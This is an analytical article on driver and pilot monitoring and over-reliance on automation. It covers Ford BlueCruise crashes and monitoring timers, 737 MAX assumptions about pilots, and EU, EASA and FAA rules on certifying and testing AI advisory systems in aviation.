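| Torque on the wheel | One who nudges the wheel while reading | One whose hand rests lightly on the wheel |
| Touch | One who holds the wheel and looks at a phone | One wearing thick gloves |
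| Head position | One who faces forward but looks down | One who turns to check a blind spot |
| Gaze | One who faces the road while daydreaming | One who checks the mirrors often |

Torque is the weakest of these signals. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected torque for 25 seconds of that time. For the rest of that time, the driver may have been holding the wheel lightly or not at all, and the sensor could not distinguish the two. A weight on the wheel can also produce torque, so IIHS checks in its ratings whether the system accepts a weight in place of a hand.

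A camera tracks where the driver is looking, which is a closer measure of attention, but its accuracy is limited. Ford's camera can be off by up to 4.1 degrees. If the lower edge of the windscreen is 91 centimetres from the driver's eyes, that is an error of about 6.5 centimetres, enough to confuse the road with the top of the dashboard. Even a perfectly accurate camera would not measure what the driver takes in.

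Ford's camera system detects only distraction, not drowsiness or alcohol impairment. A separate Ford feature detects drowsiness from variations in steering, so it works only when the driver is steering. When a tired driver switches on BlueCruise, the car takes over the steering and can no longer detect drowsiness this way.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70 mph. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for the last 400 metres, or 12 seconds. Another driver had changed lanes shortly before to avoid it. The Mach-E hit the Honda without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

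The Ford's driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again eight seconds before, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

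The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout those five seconds and gave no warning. The timer went back to zero each time he looked at the road, and a 0.2-second look was enough.

A look that short is rarely enough to recognise an unexpected hazard. In laboratory experiments that NTSB cites, people could detect obvious road hazards from less than half a second of video when half the scenes contained one. When only 1% of scenes did, they missed 57% of the hazards. A nearly empty motorway at night is much more like the second case, because hazards there are rare.

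The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems too high, because most of the glance that triggered the first warning came before those 30 seconds. The recorded glances total 10 to 13 seconds, although he may have looked away at other times.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, but the Ford hit the Elantra without braking or steering. The crash killed both stopped drivers, one standing in the road and the other getting out of his car.

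The NTSB estimates the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A blood test also found THC. The car had warned her to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash and registered her eyes on the road within three seconds. For the last five seconds before the crash, it recorded with high confidence that her gaze was continuously on the windscreen.

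The camera saved one picture, taken two seconds before impact. The driver's eyes are open and she is facing forward, with her left hand around a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they would not show whether she was using an app.

Investigators then tested whether the system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. They seated a man in the same posture in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system recorded him as looking at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, it correctly recorded him as looking at the instruments. The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column, so it can't capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

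The test involved one man, who was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that the system can make this error and, together with the picture, that it probably did so in the crash, but it can't prove what the driver was looking at.

### Why the cars did not brake

Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stationary cars, and braking hard for a bridge endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention this limit.

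Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars, but it acts only when the radar and camera together detect an obstacle with very high confidence. In Philadelphia, the car first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. Ford told investigators that it would not expect this generation of technology to react to a stationary car at night and at such speeds.

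The driver was therefore the main protection against a failure that Ford knew could happen, and the monitoring system was supposed to keep the driver ready for it. Both crashes happened within half a minute of a warning that got the driver to look up.

NTSB gives the probable cause in San Antonio as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation display. The distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. The car's inability to detect the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have been due to its driver's drinking. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The distraction stemmed from overreliance on and misuse of the automation. Her speed also contributed, as did Ford's failure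 to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise.

The evidence from San Antonio is strong for distraction but less direct for overreliance. Drivers of ordinary cars also look at navigation screens, and nobody knows how this driver behaved when he steered manually. Still, steering manually at 75 mph while looking at a screen for four seconds out of five would be hard, so the automation at least made his behaviour possible. In Philadelphia, the alcohol could explain the failure to respond even without overreliance.

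### Two timers and the same driver

Much depends on the reset rule. Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at the central screen for 1.6 seconds and then at the road for 0.4 seconds, and two monitoring systems receive the same perfect record of the driver's gaze.

The first uses a resetting timer, like Ford's. It counts how long the driver's eyes are off the road, resets to zero whenever they return to it, and triggers a warning at five seconds.

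The second uses an accumulating timer. It adds up the time the driver has spent looking away from the road in the last 30 seconds and triggers a warning when the total reaches ten seconds. It resets only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds without a break. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, uses these figures in its test for repeated short glances.

| Time | What the driver has just done | Resetting timer | Accumulating timer |
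|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s | Looked at the screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 2.0 s | Looked at the road | 0 | 1.6 s |
| 3.6 s | Looked at the screen | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |
| 4.0 s | Looked at the road | 0 | 3.2 s |
| 12.0 s | Looked at the road for the sixth time | 0 | 9.6 s |
| 12.4 s | Started a seventh look at the screen | 0.4 s | 10.0 s: warning |

With the resetting timer, the driver could continue like this for an hour, looking away from the road 80% of the time, without getting a warning. The accumulating timer triggers a warning after 12.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 372 metres.

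The accumulating timer also produces false alarms. A careful driver in heavy traffic might alternate between one second on the mirrors and side windows and 1.5 seconds on the road ahead. If the system counts only glances through the windscreen as attentive, it will have recorded ten seconds of inattention after 23.5 seconds and will warn the driver unnecessarily. Designers can avoid this by counting mirror checks as attentive, but then the camera has to distinguish a glance at a mirror from a glance at something next to it.

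Another option is a draining timer, which counts up while the driver's eyes are off the road and down at the same rate while they are on it. With a five-second limit, it would warn the driver looking at the screen after 7.4 seconds and never warn the one checking mirrors. But it would also never warn a driver who keeps looking at a phone for two seconds and then at the road for two seconds.

Drivers can adapt to the accumulating timer as well. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 2.9 seconds and back at the road for two would keep resetting the timer and stay within Euro NCAP's three-second limit for a single glance, despite having their eyes off the road 59% of the time.

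A better timer might not have prevented the San Antonio crash either. If the driver had looked away for eight seconds before the second warning and had not cleared the total afterwards, the total would have reached ten seconds no later than 2.6 seconds before impact. In a simulator experiment that NTSB cites, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard. A warning that late might have reduced the speed of the impact but probably would not have prevented it. An accumulating timer would help more if it stopped the driver from falling into the pattern earlier in the trip.

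None of these timers would have helped in Philadelphia, where the system recorded no time with the driver's eyes off the road in the last five seconds. Preventing that error requires a better camera position or a way to recognise the phone.

### Do warnings change how people drive?

Drivers respond quickly to warnings. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car had twice told the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and both times it detected them within two seconds. The Tesla drivers in the month-long IIHS study also responded promptly, even as they looked away more often. The total time drivers spend looking away and the number of hazards they miss would therefore be better measures of monitoring than response time.

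The existing evidence can't separate the effect of monitoring from that of the automation. Drivers in the IIHS study might have become even more distracted without reminders, but no comparison group drove the same car with monitoring switched off, which would be dangerous on public roads. A safer experiment would give similar drivers the same car with different timers, all at least as strict as the current one.

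Nuisance warnings can make the problem worse. The Tesla drivers often got a warning when they already had a hand on the wheel, and they may have come to treat warnings as something to silence, like pilots who have heard too many needless alarms. A camera reduces this problem, but stricter gaze limits can create new nuisance warnings, as with the driver checking the mirrors.

Ford had evidence before it launched BlueCruise in 2021 that drivers could miss warnings. *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* (Jacobs) describes an early Ford trial that used General Motors' Super Cruise as a benchmark. In it, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter thought the car could steer itself after losing the lane markings. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*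 reports that company documents from 2018 and 2019 also describe drivers who stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings to take over.

Ford told the newspaper that it refined the dashboard graphics and warning messages before the launch, and that its research since then has found no sign of confusion. Clearer messages probably help people who misunderstand the system, but they would have helped the San Antonio driver less. He or she had owned the car since it was new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seems to have understood how BlueCruise worked.

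The NTSB considers it more effective to design automation that keeps drivers involved than to warn them after they become disengaged. It cites research that found drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with a system that centres the car less precisely, because they can feel that the system is imperfect. This works only if their hands are on the wheel. BlueCruise lets drivers adjust the steering without switching the system off, but hands-free mode doesn't require them to, and neither driver was doing so before the crashes.

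### Ford's response

After the findings came out, Ford said it "remains committed to safety" and would seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The company also noted that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is true but does not address the criticism of the monitoring system, because Ford designed the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds and a car with no defects would do the same.

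About two months before the findings, Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) called driver monitoring a "non-negotiable safety guardrail" and contrasted it with systems that measure only steering torque. NTSB agrees that combining a camera with torque sensing is better than torque sensing alone. It also notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other carmakers' systems, so a good relative rating does not mean the monitoring is adequate.

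Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but whether they do is in dispute. The company's other main argument is the distance its customers have driven hands-free, which passed one billion miles in autumn 2026, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Ford would need a complete count of crashes to calculate a crash rate from that distance, but it learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators.

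Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford plans a new generation of BlueCruise that will handle motorway interchanges and merges, and later traffic lights and four-way stops. That will require different monitoring, because a good driver looks left and right at a four-way stop, and a system that counts drivers as attentive only when they look through the windscreen would treat those checks as distraction.

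### Could a cockpit monitor its pilots?

The nearest equivalent to driver monitoring in airliners, which do not routinely carry cameras that time the pilots' glances, is the crew alertness monitor on some Boeing aircraft. If the pilots have not used certain controls or the radio for a set time, a message prompts them to respond, and an alarm follows if they don't. This can wake a sleeping crew. But like a torque sensor, the monitor measures activity, and a pilot can respond by pressing a switch without checking anything.

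Gaze is harder to interpret in a cockpit than in a car because where a pilot should look depends on the situation. On a visual approach much of the pilot's attention belongs outside, while in cloud it belongs on the instruments. A camera might still help with specific tasks, such as detecting that a captain accepted an app's choice of diversion airport without looking at the runway notices. It would not catch a captain who read the closure notice and trusted the app anyway.

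The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in North America, has long opposed the cockpit video recorders that the NTSB has recommended for accident investigations. Its main objections are that the recorders invade pilots' privacy, that employers could misuse the footage or someone could leak it, and that investigators could misinterpret what it shows a pilot doing.

A live monitor could avoid some of these problems by analysing the images and deleting them immediately. Ford says BlueCruise sends the company no images during regular use. However, the Mach-E keeps a picture from just before a crash, and in the Philadelphia crash that picture was the best evidence that the driver was holding a phone. Investigators would want similar images from a cockpit, so pilots have reason to expect that a monitoring system would also be used as a recorder.

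Pilots' unions also worry that monitoring could be used to justify smaller crews. Manufacturers and regulators in Europe have studied flights on which one pilot rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. The aircraft would then need to detect whether the remaining pilot had fallen asleep or become ill. A camera might do that reliably, but it would not replace a colleague who can question the plan, for example by asking whether every other flight bound for Hamburg is also heading for Hanover.

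## How aviation authorities set and test oversight requirements

Airliners have no equivalent of Ford's driver-facing camera, so aviation authorities have no onboard means of knowing whether the crew is checking automated advice. They do most of their work beforehand, when they approve the equipment, training and procedures. At that stage, they have to judge whether ordinary crews will catch an error that may not appear for years.

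### Rules for all cockpit equipment

Two design rules matter most for oversight on large aeroplanes. Each has the same rule number and nearly the same wording in the US regulations and in CS-25, EASA's certification specifications for these aircraft.

The first, 25.1302, covers systems that the crew use from their seats. Europe adopted it in 2007 and the United States in 2013. The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely perform every task the equipment is meant for. In particular:

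- The controls and information the task requires must be present, clear and usable in the time available.
- Pilots must be able to see the effects of their actions wherever safety depends on it.
- The equipment must behave predictably and let pilots intervene in a way that suits the task.
- As far as practicable, it must help pilots manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

The requirement on errors excludes sabotage, recklessness and lapses in manual flying skill, but not complacency or automation bias. A manufacturer could hardly argue that such errors are unexpected, because people have followed wrong advice in experiments for three decades. The rule therefore already covers over-reliance, although it does not limit how often a crew may miss a machine's error.

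The second rule, 25.1322, covers alerts and sorts them by urgency.

| Alert | What the crew has to do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice immediately and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Notice, and possibly respond afterwards | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Alerts must stay understandable when several occur at once, and the design must minimise false and nuisance alerts. The rule also limits the use of red and amber for anything other than alerts. A built-in diversion assistant that marked slightly wet runways in red, as the one in the Hamburg scenario did, would be hard to reconcile with that limit.

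That assistant ran on a tablet, however, and both rules apply only to equipment that is part of the aircraft. Airlines get permission to use tablet apps under separate operating rules, which in Europe require them to assess each app's risks and interface. The same ranking of airports can therefore need full design approval on the main displays but only a lighter review on a tablet, although recommending the wrong airport is equally harmful in both cases.

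### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The text of 25.1302 is short, but showing compliance with it is a long process. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2022), which proposed revisions to the rule, contains about one page of rule text and 55 pages of guidance on it. Applicants need more evidence the newer and more complex a system is, and the more closely it is connected to other systems.

Suppose a manufacturer builds a diversion app into the navigation display. Engineers can use drawings to show that both pilots can reach the "Reject" button. They can list the steps of a diversion and estimate how long each one takes. In a simulator, crews can use the app during an engine fire, which would be too dangerous to stage in the air. Flight tests can cover what simulators reproduce badly, such as glare and turbulence.

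The accuracy of an analysis depends on its assumptions about what pilots do. Another rule, 25.1309, requires any failure that could destroy the aircraft to be extremely improbable, which by convention means less than once in a billion flight hours. In its guidance on that rule, EASA considers it unfeasible to put a probability on crew errors. If the signs of a failure are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analyst may assume that the crew will take the right action. The calculation then treats the crew's response as certain, even though it includes a failure rate for every component.

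### What Boeing assumed about pilots of the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crashes showed how badly that assumption can fail. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together, the crashes killed 346 people.

Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. It relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor kept reading too high, MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot corrected the movement. This was action by exception, and before the first crash the pilots' manuals did not explain that the system existed.

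Boeing classed an unintended activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That rating assumed pilots would easily recognise the movement, pull back on the controls, trim away the extra force and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure to cut power to the stabiliser. According to a 2020 report by the US House transport committee, Boeing expected a typical response within four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and judged the outcome catastrophic. The stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and completes its full movement in less than ten.

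Boeing had tested the response in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the failed sensor that would cause the movement. In the real flights, that sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first while the nose kept dropping.

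Three crews faced the fault and responded differently. The day before the first aircraft crashed, its Lion Air crew cut power to the stabiliser, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and landed safely. The next day, the captain corrected the stabiliser's movement more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued warnings about the fault. They cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand, and they appear to have switched the power back on.

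In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that a failure could trigger, and to require the same for other airliners whose approval assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions with pilots, and to set standards for displays that help crews identify the underlying failure.

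The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors, activated only once per event and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the column. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator. EASA went further and allowed crews to silence a falsely triggered stick shaker. Congress barred the FAA from approving new airliners after 2022 unless they had an alerting system that ranks warnings, cautions and advisories. It later exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval but required safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

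Most of these changes reduce what the pilot has to do, which is more dependable than expecting faster responses. The recommendation to validate assumptions in general is harder to carry out. For a diversion app, it means testing crews in the kind of situation that would produce a bad recommendation. If the most likely cause is an outdated runway database, the test should give crews the outdated data during the emergency that forces the diversion, while the radio is busy and other alerts are sounding.

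### What the EU's AI Act adds

MCAS contained no machine learning, and the cockpit rules apply whether or not a system uses it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

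Article 14 also requires the provider to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. Awareness is a weak requirement, because the students in Skitka's experiment who had learned about these errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. A provider might satisfy the wording with a paragraph in a training manual that doesn't make crews check the output any more often.

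Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft because the Act leaves most aviation products to existing aviation law, which Article 108 amends. When the European Commission adopts rules under that law for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including those on oversight. EASA is mainly responsible for translating these requirements into aviation terms.

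For the same reason, the Act's timetable matters less to manufacturers of cockpit systems than EASA's does. Most of the Act's high-risk provisions were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

### EASA's first proposal for AI rules

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a general framework of proposed specifications for all of aviation, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the specifications respond to the Act's high-risk requirements and should maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal will connect the framework to the rules for each field. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the whole project, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling.

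EASA's AI framework is not yet binding in the cockpit. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period. It ended in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

The most detailed account of the contents in plain language is 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on an unofficial website about drone rules. The proposal covers EASA's Levels 1 and 2, from systems that inform a pilot to those that share tasks with one. It excludes:

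- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning in operation
- hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with hand-written logic, where the effect on safety is high
- AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check

For systems within scope, the applicant rates each hazard from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no effect on safety, and estimates how often it could occur. Together, these determine an assurance level from AL2, the most demanding, to AL6. 120magl gives the example of a system that taxis the aircraft automatically. A failure might reduce safety significantly without killing anyone, so the hazard could be H3 and the system would need AL3, with rigorous testing and a fallback procedure. The scale presumably starts at AL2 because AL1 would be for the catastrophic failures that the proposal excludes.

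Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA's earlier position was to keep machine learning out of components at the two highest levels of criticality. 120magl's summary suggests that only the highest level is now excluded, which would be a slight relaxation.

The section on human-centred design requires operational explainability, situational awareness shared by the human and the AI, and ways to reassign tasks between them and manage errors. EASA's 2024 concept paper placed over-reliance under the ethics assessment, but Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows it moving to human factors. This change is sensible because human-factors specialists are used to testing crews in a simulator and counting what they miss, whereas an ethics assessment can end with a written justification.

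Until the rules are complete, authorities fill the gaps case by case. The UK CAA wrote *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition for individual approvals, because the specifications for small aircraft did not adequately cover explainability. The first systems approved are likely to be modest. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names alerts for aircraft at risk of overrunning the runway, followed by systems that detect other traffic. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 systems before 2035.

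### The FAA starts with individual projects

The FAA approves individual products first and plans to derive general standards from them, whereas EASA writes general guidance before approving products. The FAA mainly uses issue papers, documents in which it and an applicant agree on how to show that a novel feature is safe. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA calls for starting with narrow, less critical functions and using existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate.

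| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | General framework, then rules for each field | Individual projects, then general standards |
| Early approvals | Special conditions based on its concept paper | Issue papers agreed with each applicant |
| Learning during operation | Not permitted in certified systems | Not in initial approvals |
| Where to start | Levels 1 and 2, without the most critical functions | Advisory functions with minor consequences |

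Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe one of the first cases. Collins wanted to replace a slow calculation with a small neural network in a function that recommends the best cruising altitude to the pilot. The company gave the FAA a paper describing the network, the conditions it was designed for, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would be enough, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper.

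A neural network that replaces an existing calculation is unusually easy to test, because the original calculation can presumably supply the correct answer for as many situations as the engineers like. A decision about diverting a flight has no such answer, and experienced captains may disagree about it.

Some established tests don't work even in easy cases. For critical software, engineers traditionally measure what share of the code their tests have run, because an untested branch could hide a fault. In a neural network, every input runs practically the whole network, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while giving almost no evidence that the network is free of faults. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) is working on methods that both authorities could accept. In an earlier report, the two bodies concluded that traditional methods are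 not sufficient on their own.

### When a human check lowers the standard

Collins and the FAA put the altitude function in the second-lowest of five criticality levels because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. This reasoning is sound for this function because a pilot who accepts a poor altitude without checking burns some extra fuel, but other safeguards keep the aircraft away from traffic and terrain.

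The same reasoning would be dangerous for diversions. A developer might argue that a diversion app needs only light testing because the captain checks every recommendation. The app would then get a low criticality level and go into service with more errors than a stricter process would have allowed. If those errors were still rare enough that captains stopped checking, the lighter testing would no longer be justified. It would be safer to base the level on what would happen if the captain followed a wrong recommendation, and to count the captain's check only where trials show that captains make it.

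EASA takes a similar view of AI tools used by aviation organisations. In a September 2026 paper, it proposes that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. A captain who checks only the app's own data does not meet the condition of full and independent verification.

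### Pilots, manufacturers and the limits of authority

Pilots' associations want firmer limits than either authority has proposed. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European and international federations of pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA) argue that an AI system should only present options, never a fixed outcome. They want the system to show how it selected the options and how confident it is. They also want the pilot to choose, start any action and be able to override whatever follows.

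They argue that if the pilot and the system share decisions, nobody may know who is responsible for a bad one, and pilots may act to protect themselves. For example, a captain who rejects the airport the app recommends and lands somewhere worse will have to explain why, while one who follows the app can point to its recommendation. Agreeing with the app is then the safest choice for the captain's career, which gives captains another reason to rely on it too much, and better displays can't remove that reason.

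A rule that AI may only present options would protect pilots less than it seems to. In the Hamburg scenario, half the pilots who received only highlights still chose Hanover. The rule would also prohibit a machine-learning successor to TCAS, which would have to give a single order to a crew seconds from a collision. ECA and IFALPA apply the limit to AI systems regardless of capability, but the case for it is strongest when the crew has time to compare options.

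The dispute matters most at Level 2B, where the system has some authority. ECA told Halldale that it would caution against rules that might grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. EASA's proposal includes Level 2B, subject to human oversight. Developers often try to avoid the dispute. Kairós Aeroespacial, which is developing a cockpit assistant based on the FOR-DEC decision procedure, says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", but a pilot with that authority may still accept the system's recommendations without checking them.

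ECA and IFALPA also reject "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can trace, and want AI certified to the same standards as other equipment. Applied literally, those standards would exclude all neural networks, including the one that recommends altitudes, because engineers can't trace a network's weights to written requirements. If the associations want the same level of safety but would accept different evidence of it where necessary, their position is close to that of EASA, which expects additional safeguards when nobody can fully explain how a model works.

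Aviation workers in general are less wary of AI than the associations but far from enthusiastic. EASA (2025) surveyed them on eight hypothetical uses of AI and found an average acceptance of 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 7. About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use, and many worried that people would lose the skills for tasks that AI took over.

Manufacturers worry more about cost and satisfying two authorities. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports concern that compliance will need significant investment. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the FAA and EASA to harmonise their requirements or find a practical way for the two approaches to coexist. Under EASA's guidance, for example, a company that moves an approved model to different hardware must work out which objectives to reassess. This takes effort, but the requirement has a technical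 basis, because small numerical differences between computers can change a model's output.

EASA responds that its framework will let low-risk applications through approval faster. A diversion app tests that promise, because its developer will present it as low-risk advice. EASA can safely reduce the burden on developers if it asks for less paperwork about how the model works and better evidence of what crews do when the model is wrong.

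### What a trial can prove

Suppose the developer of a diversion app puts 30 crews in a simulator and gives each one wrong recommendation, and all 30 catch it. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If crews in general missed a fraction *p* of such errors, the chance that 30 would all succeed is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the trial can't rule out with 95% confidence:

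highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of crews)

If all 30 crews in a trial catch the error, the result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 9.5%, or almost one crew in ten. To show a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence, the developer would need about 300 crews with no misses.

| Crews tested | Highest plausible miss rate if none miss the error | If one misses it |
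|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The number of crews needed for the test depends on how often the app is wrong. Suppose the authority wants crews to follow a wrong recommendation in at most one diversion in 10,000. If the app is wrong once in 200 diversions, crews may miss no more than 2% of its errors, and showing that requires a test in which about 150 crews all catch the error. If the developer improves the app so that it is wrong only once in 1,000 diversions, crews may miss up to 10% of its errors, and a test in which 29 crews all catch the error is enough.

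Improving the app looks cheaper and is often the better way to pass, but the calculation assumes a fixed miss rate. Crews will probably check a more reliable app less. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 30% as the app improved, wrong diversions would reach three in 10,000. The developer therefore has to measure the miss rate with crews who are used to the improved app.

Giving each crew several errors is a tempting way to save money. Thirty crews with ten errors each make 300 trials, but a crew that checks carefully once will tend to do so again. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials:

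effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (errors per crew − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same crew, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 81 independent trials, and the highest plausible miss rate is about 3.6%. This estimate is still optimistic because the crew expects more errors after the first one.

These figures apply only to the kind of error tested. If three hundred crews notice a closed runway, that is no evidence that they would think of the traffic at Hanover. A developer has to test errors with different causes, including facts missing from the screen, and each kind will have a smaller sample than the total.

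The authority also needs a comparison group without the app, which requires an even larger sample. If 10% of crews in one group chose a bad airport and 5% in the other did, a developer would need more than 400 crews in each group to detect the difference reliably. Few developers could afford that for a single app, so an authority will usually have to combine a moderately sized trial with other evidence, such as what pilots looked at and the reasons they gave for their choices.

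### Surprise, repetition and months of use

Pilots in a certification trial know the equipment is under test, so they look for faults. Test pilots look even harder because finding faults is their job. Both groups are likely to catch more errors than a crew on a routine flight, so even a trial with a large sample tends to underestimate how often routine crews miss errors.

Surprise affects how pilots handle even emergencies they practise regularly. In 2013, Stephen Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a 747 simulator on familiar emergencies such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded well when the events came the way they do in training, but when the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more between pilots.

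A developer can restore some surprise by telling crews that the trial is about something else, such as fuel planning, and placing a wrong recommendation late in an uneventful session. All earlier recommendations should be correct, as they usually would be in service. If a third of them were wrong, the trial would measure how well pilots check a system they already distrust. Experimenters need to explain the deception afterwards, and each crew can take part only once.

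A session of a few hours cannot reproduce the effect of using an app for months when it is nearly always right. The Volvo drivers who became more distracted over a month would have looked attentive on their first afternoon. Some of the evidence must therefore come after approval, when an authority has less leverage because airlines have already bought the equipment and trained their crews.

Recurrent training is one way to collect it. Airline pilots return to the simulator about every six months, so an airline with 600 pilots could give a wrong recommendation to 300 crews in one round without paying for extra sessions. These crews would be better subjects than volunteers who first saw the app that day, because they would have used it in normal service. Word of a planted error spreads quickly, though, so the airline would need several versions of the error and could not assume that later crews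 were fully surprised.

Records from real flights can supplement this. EASA told Halldale that once a system is in service, organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. A simple indicator is how often crews reject the app's first choice, but a rate near zero could mean either that the app is excellent or that crews aren't checking it. A better indicator is how often crews accept recommendations that later turn out to have been wrong. If an airline group has 2,000 diversions a year and the app is wrong in ten of them, investigators can count how many of those ten recommendations the crews accepted. Ten cases are too few for a precise rate, but eight acceptances would be a clear reason to act.

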